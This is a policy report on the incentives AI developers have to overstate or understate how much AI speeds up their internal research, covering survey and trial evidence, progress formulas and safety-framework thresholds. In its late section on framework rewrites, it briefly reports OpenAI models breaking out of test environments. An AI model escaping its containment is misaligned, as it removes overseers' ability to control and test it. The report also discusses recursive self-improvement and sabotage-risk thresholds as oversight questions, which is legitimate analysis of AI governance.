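# Developer incentives to overstate or understate AI's contribution to internal research

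## What developers claim about AI's share of their research, and why the figures vary so much

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to help build better AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the leading US developers, all aim for it, and their staff already rely heavily on AI to write code. AI that speeds up its own development leaves everyone outside these companies less time to understand and respond to new capabilities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that outsiders depend almost entirely on what the companies choose to release. That includes self-attribution, a developer's own statement of how much of its research progress is due to AI. Investors, customers and recruits reward a large figure, but it can also bring burdens under safety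 commitments and proposed laws.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published three such figures between April and June 2026. Its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as before 2025. The median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated about four times as much output with AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company also put AI's effect on its overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling, which Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, contrasted with the code figure. All three can be true because research output can grow less than code output, and overall progress can speed up less than either.

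### The comparison nobody can observe

Any claim that AI sped up research compares what happened with what would have happened at the same company over the same period without AI assistance, which nobody observes. A company can look back at its own pace before it had useful models, but it has also hired people, bought chips and had ideas since then. If it simply compared its pace before and after, it would count the effects of those changes as AI's contribution.

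The usual remedy is an experiment. METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks in advance, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but reported the following February that the method had started to fail (METR, 2026). More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among returning developers and 4% less among new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks these results probably underestimate the speedup, because the people and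 tasks most helped by AI were the most likely to be missing.

As AI tools become more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without them for comparison. A frontier developer would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it would have to take AI away from a large part of its research staff for months while its competitors kept using it.

The remaining option is to ask people how fast they would have worked without AI, which they estimate poorly. In the early-2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. This shows that sincere people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, but the size of their error can't be used to correct surveys from 2026, when the tools are far better and the users more practiced.

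### What "speedup" can mean

Productivity uplift, the term in most headlines, is how many times more work a person does with AI than without it, whether measured or self-reported. The term is loose, and in April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguished four meanings of it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the staff survey that Anthropic reported with its Claude Mythos Preview model. The table below lists these meanings and adds the progress multiplier, the quantity that matters most for safety.

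| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | The fraction of new code that comes from a model | AI wrote 80 of every 100 lines merged this month: 80% |
| Speedup on current tasks | How much longer the work just done would have taken without AI | A chart tool took one hour and would have taken eight by hand: 8x |
| Parallel labor acceleration | The factor by which the staff would have to grow, without AI, to match the benefit AI gives | 100 researchers with AI achieve what 300 would without it: 3x |
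| Serial labor acceleration | The factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match the benefit AI gives | AI is worth as much as everyone doing four hours' work in each hour, meetings included: 4x |
| Progress multiplier | How many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would without AI assistance | A year's improvement arrives in six months: 2x |

The share of code written by AI is the easiest of these figures to count but the hardest to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% of new code at Google. Neither percentage can be converted directly into a speedup. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as fast even with 90% of code coming from AI, because AI lets people generate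 a lot of code that takes little effort to produce and is worth little. One might otherwise expect a tenfold speedup if the remaining tenth took as long to write as before.

The same problem affects the speedup on current tasks. People with AI take on jobs they would never have done by hand, such as the chart tool in the table. AI cuts that job from eight hours to one, but without AI the researcher would have skipped the tool and lost only its small value. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog called both measures "relatively useless" because they ignore how AI changes what work a company does.

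METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3x faster with AI, while three differently worded questions about value produced medians between 1.4x and 2x. METR had expected two of those three questions to get roughly equivalent answers, but they did not. The survey used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the levels may not hold for other workers. The gap between speed and value is more reliable, since the same group answered both kinds of question. A company whose staff gave similar answers could truthfully publish either 3x or 1.4x.

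Labor acceleration avoids the problem with low-value tasks because it measures the total benefit to the company by the amount of unassisted human work that would equal it. The serial and parallel versions still differ a good deal. Tripling the staff achieves less than tripling everyone's speed, because more researchers have to divide the work and keep each other informed, and some steps cannot start until others finish. An employee who answers "4x" to a question about productivity may have any of these measures in mind, or none of them very clearly. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Anthropic in April was a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55x.

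### From faster work to faster progress

Developers have tied commitments to the progress multiplier. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Its research-automation threshold is the level of AI-driven research that calls for stronger measures. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of its pace of progress. Developers usually give their verdict in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report its tests and risk judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, rated the risk from automated research as low.

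To get from labor to progress, Greenblatt uses a simplified formula:

research progress = labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

In the formula, labor is the serial labor acceleration and computing is the growth in chips available for experiments. The exponents add up to one, so a company that multiplied both inputs by four would make research progress four times as fast. AI assistance multiplies only labor. Researchers who work four times as fast with the same number of chips spend more of their time waiting for experiments, so research progress speeds up by a factor of only 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

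Research accounts for only part of the improvement in AI. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of the improvement to better algorithms and the remaining third to larger training runs, and faster staff do not make those runs larger. With algorithmic progress at 2.15 times its old rate, overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times the old rate. Even if labor really were four times as fast, overall progress would therefore fall below Anthropic's mark.

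The exponents are a judgment, however, and Greenblatt also finds it somewhat plausible that labor's exponent is 0.3 or 0.7, with computing's exponent changing to match. The next table repeats the calculation for all three labor exponents and adds the labor acceleration needed to double overall progress.

| Exponent on labor | Research progress at 4x labor | Overall progress at 4x labor | Labor acceleration that doubles overall progress |
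|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | about 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | about 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | about 3.7x |

The same survey answer can fall above or below a 2x threshold, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. By Greenblatt's account, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which a doubling requires a labor acceleration of about 8x. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. If that uplift is the 4x in the survey, a doubling would require 40x, and Greenblatt was very skeptical of that because he expected 40x to produce far more than a doubling. Anthropic had not published its reasoning, so outsiders could not tell whether it had a different theory of research or was using "uplift" in a different sense.

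Kwa's calculation starts from the amount of code instead of the survey. Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the new code is as good as the old. In the standard economic model that Kwa uses, producing eight times as much code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times (8^0.5) as productive. The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about whether coding can replace other research work or only complements it. It depends far more on the share of time spent coding. The same formula gives 1.9x if that share is 30% and 4.3x if it is 70%.

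Greenblatt's formula converts a labor acceleration of 2.8x into research progress of about 1.77x. Including the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, which Kwa leaves out, lowers the overall figure to about 1.5x. Eight times as much code is therefore compatible with less than doubled progress, even if nobody misreported anything. Whether "progress" includes those training runs also matters, because doubling it requires a labor acceleration of about 3.5x without them and about 5.3x with them.

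Kwa's starting assumptions probably give too much weight to the code figure. AI tends to use more lines for the same job, and the rough central estimate from METR's early-2025 trial was 1.83 times as many. Correcting for this, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers Kwa's range to 1.84x to 2.08x. Engineers may also be writing code that contributes little to research, in some cases because writing it has become fun. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding, and the calculation counts that help as zero. Kwa settles on about 2.5x for researchers' productivity, and notes that others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

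### Sharing out the credit

Even if people agreed on how much faster progress has become, they could still disagree about AI-attributable acceleration, the part of the increase that comes from AI rather than from more staff, more computing power or human ideas. The fullest outside attempt to estimate it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, who saw extensive internal data, judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks.

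Three weeks later, Tadepalli (2026) used Greenblatt's formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* to argue that AI's share was under 50%. METR had been confident that growth in computing for training did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the chips that run experiments. Researchers can use more of these chips when AI makes them more productive, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more, and the extra chips themselves then sped up research. If 80% means 80% of the increase, a doubled pace includes a 1.8x speedup from AI. At 50%, the speedup from AI is 1.5x.

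Part of this disagreement is about what would have happened without AI, not about the data. Without AI assistance, Anthropic might have bought fewer chips because it would have had less use for them. Analysts could reasonably credit the extra purchases to AI or count them under computing.

Chan and colleagues recommend tracking many measures together because no single one follows research automation perfectly. But companies tend to be quoted on one number at a time, and they have several defensible ones to choose from. A developer can publish its lines of code if it wants to look fast, or a cautious progress multiplier if it wants to stay below a threshold. Both numbers can be accurate, and the staff who pick them may sincerely think them the most informative. Incentives can therefore shape what the public hears through the choice of measure, even if no one slants an answer or misstates a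 result.

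## Why a developer may want to report a large contribution

Investors, customers, recruits and policymakers may all reward a developer for a large estimate of AI's contribution. The evidence for this varies considerably by audience. An investment analyst and a foreign-policy writer both used Anthropic's figures within weeks of publication, but the idea that such figures attract recruits rests mostly on commentators' opinions.

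### Investors

Investors pay for a company's expected future profits, and a common worry about AI developers is that no lead lasts long enough to be profitable. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, by the business analyst Ben Thompson, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models, which free and mainly Chinese alternatives then imitate. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, would ease that worry. If better models make research faster, the leading company could extend its lead with each new model. A developer that reports a large contribution from AI suggests to investors that this has already begun.

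In *Anthropic*, a research note for the private-market data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) cited the share of code written by Claude and the eightfold rise in code per engineer as the "strongest internal validation" of what Anthropic sells to businesses. The note appeared on June 9, five days after Anthropic published the figures, and rated the durability of Anthropic's advantage over competitors 9 out of 10. It took both figures from a newsletter and left out Anthropic's warning that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

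Rolfes warned that Anthropic's $47 billion in annualized revenue could be closer to $25 billion to $35 billion on a stricter count, but made no such adjustment to the code figures. The code figures had little effect on the conclusions. Durability makes up a fifth of the overall score, so a durability score one point lower would have reduced Anthropic's total only from 8.2 to 8.0. Rolfes judged the share price separately by asking what profit margins and revenue would justify it, a calculation that does not use code output.

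It is harder to show that claims about AI capabilities raise a company's valuation. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it described its Mythos model as too dangerous to release. But revenue growth can account for the whole increase. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives a valuation of $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion after the May 2026 funding round. Rolfes gives annualized revenue of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May, so the valuation was about 20 times revenue on both dates. Exciting claims may still have helped keep that ratio from falling, as it often does when a company gets bigger.

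A cleaner test would compare a company's share price just before and just after a claim, adjusting for movements in the whole market. Anthropic had no public share price in June. It listed on November 19 at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had set earlier (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*). By then investors had more than five months of other news to consider, so the price is very weak evidence of the effect of one essay.

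Investors sometimes pay for research prospects alone. Rolfes lists the AI startup Safe Superintelligence (SSI) at $32 billion with no revenue, though this valuation may reflect the founders' reputation and general enthusiasm for AI as well as the promise of self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes companies taking advantage of the sudden prominence of recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of RSI in current systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory named after it.

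Commentators disagree about how much this matters to a share offering. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) argued that a $2 trillion valuation would need enthusiasm for AI to keep growing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected most large investors to buy shares in all the big AI companies, which would make momentum important only "at the margins." At a valuation of $965 billion, though, 1% is nearly $10 billion.

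### Customers

The AI that developers credit with speeding up their research is largely the same AI they sell. Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic also sells to the public, and a company deciding whether to buy it may reasonably treat Anthropic's experience as a demonstration. Rolfes estimated that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that Claude Code had 54% of the business market for AI coding. More than 1,000 customers were paying over $1 million a year, about twice as many as two months earlier.

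Some customers of AI developers were starting to question what they were getting for their money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which the consultancy Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive." On the day Anthropic filed to go public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Other companies were looking at cheaper models. A developer facing these doubts benefits from pointing to a company where the tools clearly pay off, and the example it knows best is the work of its own engineers.

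Customers care about only some of the measures a developer could publish. A bank buying a coding agent wants to know how much more its programmers will produce, so it will be interested in code output and productivity uplift but have little use for a progress multiplier. Customer pressure therefore encourages a developer to publicize its largest and least informative numbers, but gives it little reason to raise its estimate of overall progress.

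Buyers can also test the product, whereas investors cannot easily test a claim about research. A customer that expects four times the output and sees much less can cut its spending the next month. That should discourage extreme exaggeration, but only imperfectly, because people misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's early-2025 trial did.

### Recruits and employees

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google for a small number of researchers. In Stratechery, Ben Thompson writes that it can offer them both the chance to create an extraordinarily powerful technology and the feeling that they are the responsible people to do it. Evidence of rapid acceleration supports both parts of this offer because it makes the work seem more important and the dangers more urgent. Thompson thinks this unity of purpose helps explain why so many people left OpenAI for Anthropic, but the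 article has no hiring data and does not separate the effect of claims about speed from the effects of pay, colleagues or the company's success.

The Anthropic Institute, which published Anthropic's figures and studies the effects of powerful AI on society, advertised in its launch announcement for analysts who would "broadcast our work to the world." Almost any new organization would advertise jobs this way, so the announcement is weak evidence that recruiting influenced the figures.

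Employees who own shares also gain when investors value the company more highly. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a company with both effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good and often worries about AI, and people hopeful about the share offering. Both groups may be receptive to a large estimate of AI's contribution, the first because it confirms their fears and the second because it raises the value of their shares.

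The effect on morale is less clear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 essay that presented the figures, quotes an employee who felt on good days that "nothing I do matters" because AI did everything better and faster. Another regretted that colleagues did each other fewer favors because they asked Claude for help instead. A company that wants to reassure its staff might prefer to say that human judgment still accounts for most of its progress.

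### Policymakers

A developer that sincerely fears a fast takeoff and wants governments to act has a strong reason to lead with its most striking number, because evidence of rapid acceleration helps persuade them that the problem is close and that they should act now. Anthropic's essay used its internal data to argue that the world should have the option of slowing AI development, and Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company planned to engage lawmakers on the subject in the following months.

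Observers had noticed these combined interests well before the essay. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who now heads the Institute, promised that the company would be more forthright in 2025 about how quickly powerful AI was arriving, and told Politico that people underrated the speed of AI progress. The programmer Simon Willison discussed the interview in a blog post, *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*. Willison tended to ignore such predictions from AI labs because the labs were both raising money and trying to influence US policy, but took Clark more seriously than most because of Clark's long-running newsletter.

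Policy readers can overlook a caveat as easily as investors do. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, treated the essay as a justified warning that understated the dangers. The article repeated the eightfold code figure without its qualification and reported that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than 11 months earlier. Anthropic had actually asked Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and Claude made it run about 52 times faster than the starting version, compared with about three times for an earlier model. The essay had warned against treating this result as a speedup in real training. Goldstein's mistake made the evidence for acceleration look stronger to an audience interested in arms control.

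The policy motive can also be self-interested, since strict rules may be easier for a large, well-funded developer to follow than for its smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture," meaning that it wanted to shape regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic rejects the charge. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company supports a rule for safety or for protection from competitors, since it could cite the same research acceleration in either case.

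When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, it said it would quietly make the model less useful to people building frontier language models, citing recent models' ability to speed up their own development. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later changed the policy to send these requests to a weaker model and tell the user. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), Thompson saw the original policy as a business decision to cut off would-be competitors, but expected Anthropic's employees to see it as a regrettable safety measure. A large estimate of AI's contribution supports the restriction under either description.

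Claims of this kind can also turn safety advocates against a developer. In November the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a statement headlined *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A developer that reports fast progress toward self-improvement may convince people of the danger, and they may then blame the developer for creating it.

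### The June 2026 timing dispute

People argued publicly about these motives in June 2026. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Regulators review a confidential draft before investors can read it, and the company can still withdraw. On June 4, the Anthropic Institute published "When AI builds itself," which described how much of the company's work AI was doing, warned that self-improving AI might arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for, and called for a way to slow development if necessary.

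Fortune reported the next day that the timing had led some observers to wonder whether the essay was partly meant to stir up excitement before the share offering (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the essay great marketing and joked that it left the reader wanting a Claude subscription and some shares. OpenAI filed its own confidential draft on June 8, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that both companies had issued warnings, released their most powerful models and filed to go public within the same two weeks.

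Critics also pointed to Anthropic's earlier behavior. Marcus described a routine of "scare, hype, release" going back to 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI then. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability, and two months later released Fable, a version with added safeguards. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to train a model only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said stopping alone while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone.

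In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, two academics questioned the substance of the essay. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe the call to slow down was genuine and thought the increase in AI-written code showed a helpful technology, not "a great leap." Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train." Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about whether it had overstated what its systems could do.

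The essay includes caveats that a sales document could easily have left out. It says that the eightfold figure is almost certainly too high as a measure of productivity and that the true benefit was probably somewhat lower than staff had estimated. One test took moments when Anthropic researchers had gone off course and compared their next steps with Claude's suggestions. The best Claude model did better 64% of the time. A footnote adds that when the researchers' next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. These caveats are good evidence against a simple attempt to deceive careful readers, but weaker evidence about the headline figures, which circulated without them.

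Anthropic's request for the option of a pause is another reason to doubt that the essay was only marketing. Investors buying into a fast-growing company would not normally want to hear that it might stop developing its main product. The essay also invites policymakers, researchers and competitors to help decide what should happen. However, Anthropic said only that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of that, and a company risks less by supporting a pause that is unlikely to happen.

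The order of events helps Anthropic somewhat more. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reported that in early May Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. On May 7 the Institute promised to publish more detail on how AI tools had sped up the company's work. Both statements came before the filing, so Anthropic did not invent the subject to accompany it. But a company prepares for a share offering well in advance and chooses its own filing date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had already called the May announcement "a positioning play," though it took the substance seriously. Clark told Axios that the aim had always been to "tell the whole story," including the risks and the benefits.

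The closeness of the two dates is evidence of a marketing plan only to the extent that it would have been less likely without one. Large AI companies make announcements so often that some will fall close to a filing by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a company makes one prominent claim about AI progress every two weeks. A filing on a random day would have a 50% chance of falling within three days of such a claim. If a marketing plan would have made the match 90% likely, the match should raise a reader's confidence in a plan from, say, 30% to about 44%, which is far from proof.

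Proof that executives chose the publication date with investors in mind would not show that the figures were wrong, because a company can also time the release of accurate figures to its advantage. Evidence of distortion would have to come from the figures themselves or from how people chose them, such as internal records that contradicted a published figure or messages in which staff rejected a better measure because it looked less impressive.

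A developer's sincerity doesn't show that its figures are accurate either. Thompson argues that Anthropic's leaders truly believe their safety case and that it is also excellent for business. If so, the critics are wrong about the motive, but the figures still need checking, because people who both believe a warning and benefit from it have little reason to look for errors that make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

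## Why a developer may want to report a small contribution

Reporting a large contribution from AI can also cost a developer money, delay its work and limit what it is free to do. The clearest examples are in safety frameworks, which require tighter security, outside review or even a halt to development once AI automates enough research. The developer sets the threshold for these measures, collects most of the evidence and decides whether a model has crossed it, so it has some reason to prefer an estimate below the threshold. The strength of this incentive depends on what the developer would have to do if a model crossed it.

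### What the thresholds require

The table below summarizes the research-automation thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Framework | Threshold | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles and research automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Security, monitoring and testing projects, reviewed risk reports, and a delay in some competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
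| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Help equal to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | As for High |
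| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Research ability that could, if poorly managed, reduce society's ability to manage AI risks | Safeguards for public release and high-risk internal use, and security against theft of the model | Google's internal governance bodies |

Anthropic defines a doubling strictly. A model must bring as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. Because gains compound, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. The new pace must also be twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

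Crossing this threshold would oblige Anthropic to do less than one might expect. At that level, it plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development, test its models and safeguards systematically, and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports (periodic assessments of catastrophic risk across its models). Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had already launched the security projects. It separately recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, including security against the most capable attackers, but does not commit to adopting them alone.

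Anthropic would have to delay development in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, it would have to wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. If all competitors with similar models had strong safeguards, it would have to match those safeguards before continuing. Neither rule applies when a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, although Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

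The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board. The board must approve the risk report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks that other companies' AI already poses. The chief executive has a financial interest in the company, which would disqualify an outside reviewer under Anthropic's rules.

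Rating a model High in self-improvement would add almost nothing to what OpenAI already does. The only requirement OpenAI lists for that level is a set of security controls, which it also requires for models rated High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

The Critical level has a far more serious consequence but is much harder to reach, at least when measured by pace. By Greenblatt's rough formula, making overall progress five times as fast would take a labor acceleration of about 34x, compared with about 5.3x for a doubling. A company well short of 34x has little reason to lower its estimate to avoid a halt. OpenAI could reach the Critical level sooner by building a superhuman research-scientist agent, but it gives no test for recognizing one.

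Google requires safeguards only for public release and high-risk internal use, and does not promise a halt. It can choose the specific measures when a model reaches the threshold. Its framework is unusual in openly relying on self-attribution. For most dangers, Google has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw out a harmful ability. But it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own record of accelerating research to judge whether a model is near the threshold. This is reasonable, but it means Google can use a low internal estimate as direct evidence that it can avoid the extra safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an independent analysis, called the framework's new governance section thin and criticized its reliance on internal judgment.

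### Where the wording leaves discretion

Disagreement about how much credit AI deserves may help Anthropic less than it appears, because the company needs only to find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause of a doubling. It could call either METR's estimate of 80% or Tadepalli's of under 50% substantial. But it must also expect the trend to lead to even greater acceleration, a forecast that outsiders can't easily check.

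Whether progress has doubled is more open to judgment. METR's estimates of the pace range from 1.1x to 2.9x, so an honest analyst could defend a figure above or below 2x. Even when progress is clearly unusually fast, the conclusion can depend on how much of it is attributed to AI. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, but attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

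OpenAI's pace test depends on what counts as a generation. The company gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example and suggests that a similar step in four weeks would be fast enough. It does not explain how to compare that step with later ones, and it chooses its own model names and release dates. "Several months" could mean three or eight. OpenAI must also decide whether the model caused the improvement, but it cannot observe how fast progress would have been without the model.

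The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the threshold comes too late to be useful. If the threshold's "several months" means six, OpenAI would have made two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate before it had to stop, or about six generations at four weeks each. The essay also points out that self-improvement was the only dangerous-capability category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators.

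The same critic doubts that anyone could measure the acceleration. The research group Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. If the old and new rates were each that uncertain, and the errors were independent, a measured fivefold acceleration could be anything from about 2x to 11x. OpenAI would know that something dramatic had happened but would have trouble showing that the acceleration had passed fivefold.

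Some vagueness is hard to avoid. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will settle the question, because AI is changing too quickly. A precise test can also become obsolete, or easy to satisfy even when the danger it was meant to detect is absent. But the people making the judgment work for the company that would bear the consequences. Who those people are can also be disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denied.

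### How developers have rewritten their thresholds

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the main risks from models pursuing harmful goals of their own.

By February 10, 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold, for entry-level research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that the decision rested on more subjective judgments than it would have liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the July version has no separate threshold for entry-level research.

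The new policy took effect on February 24, the same day that Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. The timing looks convenient, but it is weak evidence of motive because a complete rewrite takes time. Anthropic had also promised to write sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. It therefore took on much of the work that a crossing would have required, so it had less to gain from finding that a model had not crossed.

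Anthropic's broader reason for the rewrite, according to Kaplan, was that stopping alone while competitors continued would not help. The new policy separates what Anthropic promises to do itself from what it thinks everyone should do. Critics can reasonably see this as a weaker promise, but a developer that would have to give up less after crossing a threshold also has less reason to deny crossing it.

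On April 2, Anthropic clarified that by doubling the pace of progress it meant progress in AI capabilities overall. Some readers had thought the February version, which described compressing two years of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 into one, might refer to researchers' productivity. Five days after the clarification, Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card, which included the survey suggesting a fourfold gain in productivity. If the threshold had referred to researchers' productivity, the survey could have put the model over it.

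The clarification was right, because progress speeds up less than researchers' productivity does. It also fits the original wording better. But an outsider who had read the threshold the other way would have expected Anthropic to report a crossing, so whether a developer reports one can depend on a definition it controls.

The July revision made a larger difference. Suppose AI had been improving by 10 points a year on some scale, but without AI assistance it would now improve by only 5 because good ideas had become harder to find. If AI assistance kept the pace at 10, the progress multiplier would be 2x. Anthropic specified that it would not count this as a crossing because the overall pace had not increased. It reasoned that the forces slowing progress might keep offsetting AI's help, so there could be a strong argument that the pace would stay steady.

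This change makes the threshold easier to check, because analysts can observe the actual pace but have to estimate the counterfactual. It also means Anthropic could truthfully tell one audience that AI had doubled its progress and another that it had not crossed a threshold defined by doubled progress. If the threshold is meant to warn when society is losing time to respond, the July wording works reasonably well. It is worse at showing how dependent a company has become on its models, though Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that could sabotage important work.

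The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to understand but acceptable. He objects to a pattern he expects, in which developers change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically falls short. He wants companies to accept some real disadvantages from following a rule even when it seems wrong in a particular case, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the rule should not apply. He still thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about which models to release.

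OpenAI has both tightened and loosened its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 it made self-improvement a separate category and said that more capable models would need more planning. The same update allowed it to consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had earlier promised not to release anything above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) found experts divided over the changes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

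Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, after models broke out of its test environments. This time it was adding requirements, including stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to make the new practices official. A developer that rewrites its rules when a model approaches them isn't necessarily weakening them, but outsiders have to compare the versions to find out.

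### Laws, lawsuits, competitors and credit

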